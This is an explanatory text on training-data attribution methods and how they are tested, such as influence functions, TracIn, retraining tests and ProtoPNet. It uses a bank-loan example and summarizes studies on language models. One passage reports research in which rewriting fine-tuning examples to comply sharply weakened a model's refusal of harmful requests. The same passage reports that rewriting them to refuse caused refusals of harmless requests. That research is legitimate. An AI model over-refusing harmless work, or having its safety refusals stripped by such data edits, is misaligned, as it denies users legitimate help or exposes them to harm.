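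3. Call the change in the parameters $\Delta = \theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. For a small change, the new slope is roughly the old slope plus the curvature times the change: $0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + [H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)]\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$.
4. The first term is zero by step 1. The term $\epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\Delta$ multiplies two small quantities, so drop it. What remains gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
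5. Removing the example is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the parameters change by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
6. To get the change in a prediction, multiply by the prediction's own gradient. Koh and Liang use the loss on a test example instead, which gives $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.

For the point (3, 6), the line predicts 4.929, so the error is 1.071 and the gradient is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214. The Hessian is the average of x², or 14/3. Step 5 gives a change in w of (1/3) × (3/14) × (−3.214) = −0.230. At x = 2 the prediction changes by twice that, −0.459, while the true change is −1.286. For the point (1, 1), the same calculation gives +0.092, close to the true change of +0.099.

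### Why the estimate fails for a point with a strong pull

The error comes from the term dropped in step 4. The formula treats the curvature as fixed, but removing a point reduces it. The third point contributes 9 of the 14 in the sum of x². Removing it leaves only 5, so the line moves much further than the formula predicts. The first point contributes only 1, so removing it hardly changes the curvature.

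Removing the third point gradually shows the same thing. Halving its weight lowers the prediction by 0.338, and removing the other half lowers it by a further 0.947. The influence function takes the slope at full weight and extends it in a straight line.

A point's fraction of the curvature is its leverage, h, which is 9/14 for the third point and 1/14 for the first. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) divides each estimate by 1 − h. This gives −0.459 / (5/14) = −1.286 for the third point and 0.092 / (13/14) = 0.099 for the first. Both corrected estimates are exact because the squared error of a linear model has the same curvature everywhere. For logistic regression, the correction is approximate but needs little extra computation.

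Leverage also explains why the problem gets worse in large models. In ordinary linear regression, the examples' leverages add up to the number of parameters. If a bank fits a model with 10 parameters to 10,000 files, the average leverage is 0.001 and the correction is negligible. With 5,000 parameters, the average is 0.5, and a typical estimate is only half as large as it should be. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) describes a related problem. An example's influence depends only on that example when there are few parameters and very many examples, but it also depends on all the other training examples when the two numbers are comparable.

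The effect of removing a group of points is even harder to estimate. Removing both of the first two points leaves the line fitted to (3, 6) alone and raises the prediction by 0.714. The separate influence estimates add up to 0.459, and the rescaled ones to 0.613. Each rescaling accounts for the curvature lost by removing one point, but not for the removal of the other.

### What influence adds to similarity

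Koh and Liang compare their influence function with plain similarity for logistic regression and find two differences. The influence function gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly, and to examples that push the parameters in a direction that barely worsens the fit to the rest of the data. In a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, plain similarity would rank every training image of a 7 as helpful for recognising another 7. The influence function shows that many of them are harmful, because by the model's measure they are so unlike the test image that they make the model less confident.

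### Which assumptions deep networks break

The derivation depends on four assumptions:

- *The parameters are exactly at a minimum.* Engineers often stop training a network earlier, to save computing time or to avoid overfitting, so the slope in step 1 is not zero.
- *The loss has first and second derivatives.* A ReLU unit has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps. Koh and Liang had a similar problem with another model and replaced the corner with a smooth curve before computing influence.
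- *The loss is strictly convex.* This means that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which guarantees that $H$ has an inverse. The loss of a deep network isn't bowl-shaped.
- *The change is small.* This fails for a point with high leverage, whatever the type of model.

Replacing y = wx with y = a × b × x, the smallest possible two-layer network, makes the loss non-convex. Every pair of values whose product is 1.643 fits the three points equally well, such as a = 1 and b = 1.643, or a = 2 and b = 0.821. The loss is constant along this curve of solutions, so the Hessian has a direction with zero curvature and can't be inverted. Removing an example also no longer determines a single set of parameters, because retraining could end anywhere on a new curve.

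The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. The inverse then exists if λ is large enough, but damping also changes what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces most of the mismatch between the formula and retraining in neural networks to three causes. The formula starts from the trained network, while retraining starts from scratch. Damping penalises any move away from the current parameters. And if training stopped early, retraining may also improve the fit to the remaining examples, regardless of which one was removed.

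Bae and colleagues argue that the formula is a good estimate of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly what happens if engineers raise the finished network's loss on one file while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly unchanged. That may be enough to find a mislabelled file, but it is weaker support for telling Ana that the bank would have approved her if a certain customer had never existed.

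### Cheaper formulas and different questions

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang avoid forming the full matrix by computing the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ once for each test example, using repeated steps that each take about as much computation as a gradient. They then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

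*Gradient similarity* leaves out the Hessian. It scores a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the case being explained, so a high score means that a training step on one would also reduce the loss on the other. In the three-point model, leaving out the Hessian would only rescale the scores, since there is just one parameter. In a larger model, it ignores how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the other training data. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes this shortcut as common, with mixed results. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outliers with very large gradients can also get inflated scores. One fix is to compare only the directions of the gradients.

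*K-FAC* keeps a simplified Hessian. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that K-FAC first replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, then treats each layer separately. Within a layer, K-FAC assumes that the incoming activations and the gradients coming back from the output are statistically independent, which lets it split the layer's huge matrix into two small factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has 10¹² entries and the two factors have 2 million in total.

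*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which measures a training example's influence from the training run itself rather than from a hypothetical change to the dataset. TracIn adds up the changes in the test case's loss over every step that uses the example. To a first approximation, each change is the learning rate (the step size) times the dot product of the loss gradients for the training example and the test case.

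Suppose the three-point model starts at w = 0 and takes one step on each point with a learning rate of 0.05, and we track its prediction at x = 2 instead of a loss. If it trains on the third point, then the second, then the first, they raise the prediction by 1.8, 0.04 and 0.008 respectively. In the opposite order, the first point raises it by 0.1, the second by 0.38 and the third by 1.584. The credit each point gets therefore depends on the order. Early in training, even the first point raises the prediction, though it will eventually hold it down.

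The exact version of TracIn assumes that each training step uses one example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. In practice, TracIn uses gradients at a few saved checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may make the estimates less accurate.

*Unrolling* methods also follow the run, but they account for what happens after each step. When the third point comes first, it raises w by 0.9. The step on the second point then shrinks that push by a factor of 0.8, and the step on the first point shrinks it by 0.95, which leaves 0.684. Skipping the third point would therefore lower the final prediction by 1.368 and not by TracIn's 1.8. For a network, let $g$ be the example's gradient at step $s$, the step that used it, and let $g_{\text{test}}$ be the test case's gradient at the end of training. The general formula is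 then

$\eta_s\, g_{\text{test}}^\top\, (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})\, g$

where $\eta_t$ and $H_t$ are the learning rate and the Hessian at step $t$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and step $T-1$ is the last. The brackets carry the push through all the later steps. The formula requires neither convexity nor a finished training run. But Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that such formulas assume plain gradient descent, while engineers train most modern networks with AdamW, which keeps a running memory of past gradients and rescales each step. They derive a version for AdamW. Some error remains in either case, because each step is a straight-line approximation. A higher learning rate makes each error larger, and a longer run gives the errors more steps in which to accumulate.

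Yeh and co-workers proposed *representer points* in 2018. The method writes the output of a network's last layer as a sum over training examples. Each term is the similarity between the last-layer inputs of the training example and the case being predicted, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient measures how sensitive the loss on that training example still was to the model's output when training ended. The sum is exact if the last layer is at a minimum of a loss that includes a penalty on large weights.

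Adding such a penalty, ½w², to half the summed squared errors of the three-point model changes w to 23/15 and the prediction at x = 2 to 3.067. The representer formula splits this prediction into −1.067 − 4.267 + 8.400. Splitting it by labels, as before, gives 0.133 + 0.533 + 2.400. Both splits are exact, but the second point opposes the prediction under the representer formula and supports it under the split by labels, so writing a prediction as a sum over examples doesn't by itself determine what each example did.

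*Datamodels* (Ilyas et al., 2022) treat the training process as a black box. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output for the case of interest, and fit a linear formula that predicts this output based on which examples were in the subset. The formula's weights describe the average effect of including each example across many possible datasets, not the training history of the particular network that refused Ana.

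| Method | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | One gradient per training example |
| TracIn | One gradient per training example at every saved checkpoint |
| K-FAC | An extra pass over the data to fit the two factors, then full-size gradients for scoring |
| Unrolling | A record of the training run and a backward pass through all its steps |
| Representer points | Last-layer inputs for every example, and a last layer trained to its minimum |
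| Datamodels | A separate training run for every subset |

Most gradient methods also have a storage problem. *LoRIF* (2026) notes that explaining many outputs requires either storing a gradient for every training example or recomputing them all each time, and in a large network each gradient is long because it has one entry per parameter. Sindlinger and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve the dot products between them.

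*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing gradients for individual training examples. The method trains one version of the finished model slightly towards its own output and another slightly away from it, then finds the training texts whose loss differs most between the two versions. The influence formula makes this plausible, because its value stays the same when the training example and the test example are swapped.

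*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that some recent methods compute the exact influence for one fixed training run. Sindlinger and colleagues left out one of these methods because it is hard to scale to many queries. Even an exact influence value shows only that an example mattered, not what the model learned from it.

### Why examples cannot show which feature the model used

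Suppose the officer sees five approved applicants, and all of them have high incomes and no missed payments. At least four lending rules would have approved them:

| Rule | High income, no missed payments | High income, missed payments | Low income, no missed payments | Low income, missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone decides | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Payment record alone decides | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
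| Both must be good | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Either is enough | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

A hundred more files like the first five would fit all four rules equally well, so a contrasting file is much more useful for choosing between them. If the model refused someone with a high income and missed payments, only the second and third rules still fit. If it also approved someone with a low income and no missed payments, only the second rule fits.

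That works because the officer started with a list of four. With two yes/no inputs there are four kinds of applicant and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and each new kind of file eliminates half of the remaining rules. With 20 yes/no inputs there are 1,048,576 kinds of applicant, and after 1,000 different kinds of file, 2 to the power of 1,047,576 rules still fit. The officer can exclude nearly all of them by assuming that the model is simple, but that assumption doesn't come from the files, and it may be false for a deep network.

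Even when the officer knows the form of the rule, examples don't show the exact cut-off for a numerical input. If the model approved a customer with an income of 6 and refused one with an income of 4, the cut-off could be anywhere in between. Real archives also lack some of the most useful comparisons, because few customers have both high incomes and many missed payments. The model may also use an input that the officer never sees, such as a postcode.

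Influence scores don't avoid this problem. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a training example may score highly because it shares a different feature with the query, one that tends to occur alongside the property of interest. To correct for this, they take two sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and subtract a training example's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. The effects of features the two sentences share should largely cancel out. Someone has to decide in advance which property to vary.

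Koh and Liang ran into the same limit in a study of hospital readmission. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients, after removing most of the children so that three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many other children. Reading the weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Calculating the influence of each training patient worked much better. For one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else. But those four patients have many things in common, so Koh and Liang also used a form of feature attribution, which calculated how changing each of the four patients' inputs would affect the result. This showed that the "child" input was largely responsible.

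Examples can still reveal differences between models that give the same answer. Koh and Liang compared an image network with a simpler model that matched pixels, and both correctly labelled a picture as a fish. Training images with similar pixels had the most influence on the simpler model, and the fish among them mostly helped it predict the correct label. Some of the most helpful images for the network, however, were dogs. Koh and Liang concluded that the network had picked up on the distinctive look of clownfish. Their interpretation of the pictures is reasonable, but the influence scores don't show which features the network used.

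### Similarity inside a network

Choosing neighbours by a network's hidden activations ties the examples to the model, but it also puts the unexplained part of the model into the distance. The bank's small network from the previous section shows how. Its two hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, 2 × income − 3 × missed payments)

h₂ = max(0, income + missed payments − 7)

Ben's activations are (7, 0). A customer with an income of 3.5 and no missed payments also gets (7, 0), so the two are identical inside the network. A customer with Ben's income and two missed payments has a file more like Ben's but gets (4, 0), which is 3 away from Ben's activations. An officer who sees the first customer as Ben's closest match can't tell from the file that one missed payment offsets $15,000 of income in the network.

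Other matches pair customers who look even less alike. Someone with an income of 1 and one missed payment has the same activations, (0, 0), as someone with an income of 2 and four missed payments. The distance also weights both units equally, while the final score weights h₂ twice as heavily as h₁, so two customers at the same distance from Ben can have quite different scores.

With two hidden units, anyone can trace these matches back to the formulas. In a deep network, the activations come from many layers of such steps, and each layer gives a different set of neighbours. To explain why two files are close, the bank would have to explain the layers that produced their activations, which make up most of the network. It could explain its original nearest-neighbour model completely by stating a one-line distance rule.

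## Retraining tests of whether the named examples shaped the output

If the bank's software lists 20 past customers as influential examples for Ana's refusal, an engineer can check the list by deleting their files, retraining the network and looking at Ana's new score. Any retraining moves scores a little, so the engineer also needs a comparison, such as deleting 20 random files and retraining. If Ana's score changes much more when the listed customers' files are deleted, her refusal depended on those customers. The test doesn't apply in the same way to similar examples or prototypes, because they may be worth showing even if deleting them would change nothing.

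Leave-one-out tests remove one example per run. Researchers repeat this for many examples and correlate the actual changes with the estimated ones. A Pearson correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and a Spearman correlation of 1 means they rank the examples in the same order. Values near 0 mean the estimates are of little use. Group tests remove many examples at once, which takes fewer runs and has a larger effect, but doesn't separate the contributions of individual examples.

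### Early results with single examples

Koh and Liang ran the leave-one-out test when they brought influence functions to machine learning. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes matched closely. They also tried a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across a whole image. The network had only 2,616 parameters. Although it had not finished converging, the estimated and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential images.

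Koh and Liang also changed training examples instead of removing them. They used a network that told dogs from fish, with its last layer trained on 1,800 images, and it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they used influence to alter one training image by an amount too small to see, then retrained the last layer. This flipped 57% of the predictions. Altering ten training images for each test image flipped all but one. The formula clearly found examples that could control a prediction, but the experiment tested only the easy case where the retrained part is a logistic regression.

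Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on larger networks. On handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in the small network but 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. The correlation could also be low in a tiny network trained on flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly, so approximating the Hessian was not the only problem. In that network, the correlation was 0.97 if training included a penalty on large weights and 0.51 if it didn't. Widening the layers from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56.

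On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. This is partly a limitation of the test, since removing one photograph in 1.2 million may change almost nothing. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for longer without removing any photographs, the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.679, which can easily hide the effect of one missing photograph. They suggested removing groups of photographs instead.

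Bae and colleagues explained the poor match differently. They divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three are the causes described in the previous section. The other two are errors in the calculation itself, which were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Basu and colleagues had continued training from the finished network in most of their tests, so retraining from scratch can't explain their low correlations. Damping and early stopping may.

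### Replaying a training run

Deng and colleagues use a version of the test with much less noise. They skip one example at one step of training and replay all the other steps exactly as before. This measures the effect of using the example once, which is narrower than the effect of leaving it out of the data entirely.

On this test, the AdamW formula did better than the one that assumes plain gradient descent. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at the lowest learning rate tested. For the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

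Rounding and hardware add only a little error, but treating each step as linear can add a lot. Even with the AdamW formula, the correlation for a small image network was 0.79 at a low learning rate and 0.09 at a rate 100 times higher. Engineers choose the learning rate to make training work well, so they may unknowingly pick one that makes a list of influential examples nearly worthless. Deng and colleagues partly address this with an error estimate that needs no retraining. Its Spearman correlation with the size of the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a bank could at least flag the least reliable scores.

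### Finding the sentences that taught a language model

Deleting the top-ranked examples can show that they mattered, but not that the method found the most relevant ones. Sindlinger and colleagues instead started with something a language model could learn, such as the rule that "The boy hurt himself" is right and "The boy hurt herself" is wrong. They searched the training text for every sentence with this kind of construction, then trained one model on the full text and another on the text without those sentences. If only the first model preferred the correct version, the removed sentences had probably made the difference, and a good influence method should rank them near the top.

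The team trained models with the same design as GPT-2 on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. For facts, they also trained one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They compared gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar, which estimates the curvature of the loss from compressed gradients. Their baseline was BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and doesn't use the model.

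Each method ranked about five million training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. The table shows the best result that any of the three influence methods achieved with the largest models.

| What the model learned | Example of a right and a wrong version | Target sentences in the top ten | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with words like "few" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Worse |
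| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | (as above) | 26% | Worse |

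Word matching's perfect score on reflexives was easy to get, because the two versions differ only in "himself" and "herself", and a search for the difference only has to find sentences that contain "himself". But the influence methods had the same two sentences to work with, and at most three of their top ten sentences had the construction. They did better on reflexives in models trained on less text.

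K-FAC was the best method for all four kinds of grammar, TrackStar was the best for facts, and gradient similarity was generally the weakest. Comparing a right and a wrong version of a sentence helps the methods, but a real user may not be able to make that comparison. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar lists for facts and two of the kinds of grammar, but it didn't work well for reflexives and words like "anymore".

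The experiment on facts was weaker. For "anymore" and similar words, removing the target sentences lowered the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For facts, the team removed all the sentences that mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one. This lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Removing sentences sometimes even helped, because a model that has never read about Warsaw is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Only 261 facts met the requirement that the full model knew them and the filtered model didn't, and the team trained each model only once.

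### Relevant but indirect evidence

Most of the other sentences in the top ten had some connection to the test sentence. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help, because it also links a pronoun to the boy. For words like "anymore", some top sentences contained only a negative or only such a word.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC to the Wikipedia model and found that 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, while 19% mentioned both. Others contained a phrase like "capital of" with a different country or no name at all. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes the fragments to a step that puts all gradients on the same scale, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

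Suppose someone asks why a model says that Paris is the capital of France, and the software shows a sentence about an exhibition in Paris. The sentence may have helped cause the answer, since a model trained on many mentions of Paris may favour it as an answer to many questions, and each mention slightly strengthens that tendency. Or the sentence may rank highly because of how the method scales its scores. The reader can't tell which from the sentence. Readers who expect a source for the fact will think the software has failed, and those who trust the software may invent a connection.

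Retraining shows that indirect evidence matters for learning grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained the model from scratch without these 60,000, keeping the same starting parameters and training order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

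Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon in all five models tested. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12, and was generally largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test sentences lowered accuracy less. So did removing 60,000 sentences that showed the phenomenon directly, in the five cases where there were enough of them.

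The effect was also specific, since removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's evidence. Dai and colleagues found that the influential sentences, such as "The boy hurt his knee", often shared part of the phenomenon's structure. This is good evidence that the method finds more than similar wording.

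The experiment by Dai and colleagues gives much weaker support for showing anyone a list of ten sentences. They removed 6,000 times as many, and nobody knows how much those ten contributed. Smaller groups can matter when there is less data. Berdoz and colleagues trained models on a two-million-token collection of books, then removed between 20 and 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the data, and retrained. The retrained model had a higher loss on sentences the original model had generated when their method chose the passages than when word matching or two other methods did. However, they tested only four sentences.

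Berdoz and colleagues also used a quicker check. They trained the finished model for one more step on the chosen passages and measured how much the probability of its earlier output changed. With ten Wikipedia passages, TrackStar's choices changed it by 8.9% on average and random ones by 8.8%. Word matching changed it by 57% and their own method by 78%. With only one passage, word matching produced the largest change.

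### Choosing ten examples from thousands

Nobody can read 60,000 sentences, so an explanation has to leave out almost all of them. Most systems show the examples with the highest scores. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) notes that these tend to include outliers, which strongly influence almost every output and so reveal little about the one in question. They also tend to include near-duplicates, which add nothing new.

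Schoenegger and Roth therefore score the selected examples as a set. They take the gradient of the output that they want to explain, $g$, and try to rebuild it as a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients, $g_1$ to $g_k$. The weights $t_i$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. For one output, the score in decibels is

$10 \log_{10} \dfrac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g - \sum_i t_i g_i \rVert^2}$

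For many outputs, they average the numerator and denominator separately. A score of 0 means that the examples do no better than a gradient of zero would. Each 10-decibel increase divides the squared error by ten, so a negative score means that the examples do worse than a gradient of zero.

They tested three language models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. All had gone through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, in this case on instructions and responses. Schoenegger and Roth ranked 86,600 of the fine-tuning examples for each of 1,000 test cases and chose sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25. With ten examples, the scores were:

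| How the ten examples were chosen | Influence function | Gradient similarity | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Best of the coverage-based rules | −18.2 | −18.4 | 30.0 |
| At random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

Here "highest-ranked" means the strongest influence in either direction, or the most shared words. For both gradient-based methods, choosing the highest-ranked examples, the usual rule, did far worse than random choice, and choosing the least influential examples did best. Schoenegger and Roth's coverage-based rules instead start with the 100 top-ranked examples and pick, one at a time, examples that represent many of the others. Most versions also favour a high rank. The table leaves out the versions that started from the least influential examples. The coverage-based rules did better than the usual rule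 but still did worse than random choice, except when they started from word matching.

The result doesn't show that people should see the least influential examples, because the score depends heavily on the size of the gradients. Suppose $g$ is (1, 0) and the software shows a single example, whose weight must then be 1. An unrelated example with the gradient (0, 10) leaves a squared error of 101 and scores −20. An unrelated example with the gradient (0, 0.1) leaves a squared error of 1.01 and scores almost 0, though it is just as useless to a reader. Schoenegger and Roth explain the result differently: removing examples with little influence is least likely to change the prediction. They acknowledge they can't tell whether the low scores come from bad influence estimates or from something else.

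High scores are more informative, because a set of examples can't reach 20 decibels unless its average gradient is close to the right one. A retraining check supports this. Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one step on the chosen examples and measured whether this made its original output more likely than a step on random examples did. The correlation between this effect and the score was only 0.09 across all sets, but 0.58 among sets that scored above zero. They didn't test whether people learn more from high-scoring sets.

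### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

If an example shaped a model's behaviour, deleting it should weaken that behaviour and giving it more weight should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested both predictions on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied the models' tendency to decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used influence functions to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage this tendency most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. One encouraging example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with the response that a fictional character doesn't have one.

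Luo and colleagues then retrained each model with the examples deleted or with their weight doubled. The effects were small and unstable, and some went in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a steady pattern either. But when they kept the questions and rewrote the responses, the behaviour changed reliably. Models declined to answer more often if the new responses were refusals, and less often if they were answers. Rewriting the influential examples generally had a larger and longer-lasting effect than rewriting random ones.

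The pattern was similar in tests of whether the largest model refused harmful requests. On one benchmark it originally scored 0.84, where higher means safer. Deleting the examples that should have encouraged refusal lowered this to 0.83, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.81. Rewriting the same encouraging examples so that they complied with requests lowered the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random examples. Rewriting them to refuse made the model safer on several benchmarks but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

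A list of influential examples doesn't distinguish between examples that could change the model's behaviour if edited and examples that shaped its existing behaviour. Editing these examples could teach the model something new, so the influence scores did reflect something relevant. But deleting them didn't have the expected effect, which means their original responses had made little measurable difference. An explanation of the model's existing behaviour depends on the effect of those original responses. If a bank could make its network approve Ana by changing the outcomes in 20 old files, that wouldn't show that those files had led to her refusal.

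Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% of the data but found a clear effect, possibly because they trained their models from scratch, whereas Luo and colleagues started with models already trained on a huge amount of text. Such a model may have learned to decline questions before fine-tuning began, and the remaining fine-tuning examples may be enough to preserve that behavior. If so, the deleted examples could be relevant even though other examples can replace them.

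### Documents that show how to find an answer

Lists of influential documents can also give evidence about how language models reason. If a model solves a problem by recalling the solution, documents that contain the solution should strongly influence its output. If it has learned a general method, documents that explain or use the method should have more influence.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared these possibilities in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked five million documents from the models' original training data by their influence on each response, including its written working.

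For the smaller model, the top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Answers missing from the data don't fully explain the low figures for mathematics. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents with the answer to at least one step, but these documents ranked too low to make the top 500.

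Documents that showed a method ranked much higher. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included a document that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or code. The same documents also tended to influence other questions of the same type with different numbers. That was mostly not true of factual questions, or of control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

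This is quite strong evidence that the models did not simply look up stored solutions to these problems. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge gaps in it. They searched only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed more influential documents containing the full solutions, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also ignored the models' fine-tuning data, and the questions were far easier than the problems newer models can solve.

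The researchers couldn't check the ranking by retraining such large models without the top-ranked documents. Instead, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on reasoning and reading tasks, then removed the most influential fine-tuning examples and fine-tuned it again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random examples or ones chosen by gradient similarity. This result supports the method and shows that deleting fine-tuning examples can affect a model's output, but it doesn't directly test the ranking of the original training data.

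Even a perfect retraining test would not show what method the model uses. Suppose someone retrained the larger model without any document about slopes, and it could no longer calculate them. That would prove that the ability depended on those documents. But the original model might use the formula in the documents or a shortcut that gives the same results for small whole numbers. Finding out which would require testing the model on unusual numbers or studying the calculation inside the network.

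Similarly, if the network approves Ana after being retrained without the 20 customers on the list, the loan officer knows that the original refusal depended on those customers, but still can't tell Ana whether paying off her debts would help.

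## Tests of networks built to decide by comparing with examples

An engineer can also build a network that must compare its input with examples to produce an output. The bank's nearest-neighbour model worked this way, but it compared raw files. Comparing raw data fails for photographs, because two pictures of the same bird may share very few pixel values. A network can compare hidden activations instead, so the examples are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards.

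### ProtoPNet step by step

The best-known design is ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained it to tell apart the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011, a collection that *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes as a frequent benchmark for such networks. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

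1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each vector has between 128 and 512 numbers and corresponds roughly to one patch of the photograph.
2. The network also stores 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, which are vectors of the same length. It computes the squared distance $d^2$ between each prototype and each of the 49 patches.
3. It turns each distance into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. A squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.
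4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the photograph.
5. For each species, it multiplies the prototypes' scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 for similarity to a prototype of that species' head, and its wing scored 4.392 for similarity to a prototype of the species' wing. Anyone can follow the sum computed from these scores, as with the bank's linear model.

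At first, the prototypes are free vectors that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The loss penalises wrong answers. It also pulls some patch of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The software then ties each prototype to a real photograph by replacing it with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species. Finally, it adjusts the weights in step 5 so that each species' total comes mostly from its own prototypes.

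The user sees a crop of the training photograph that supplied the vector. The crop is approximate because the software enlarges the 7 × 7 map and draws a rectangle around the most similar 5% of pixels.

### What the constraint costs

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image networks and compared each version with the ordinary network, using photographs cropped to the bird.

| Base network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet |
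|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

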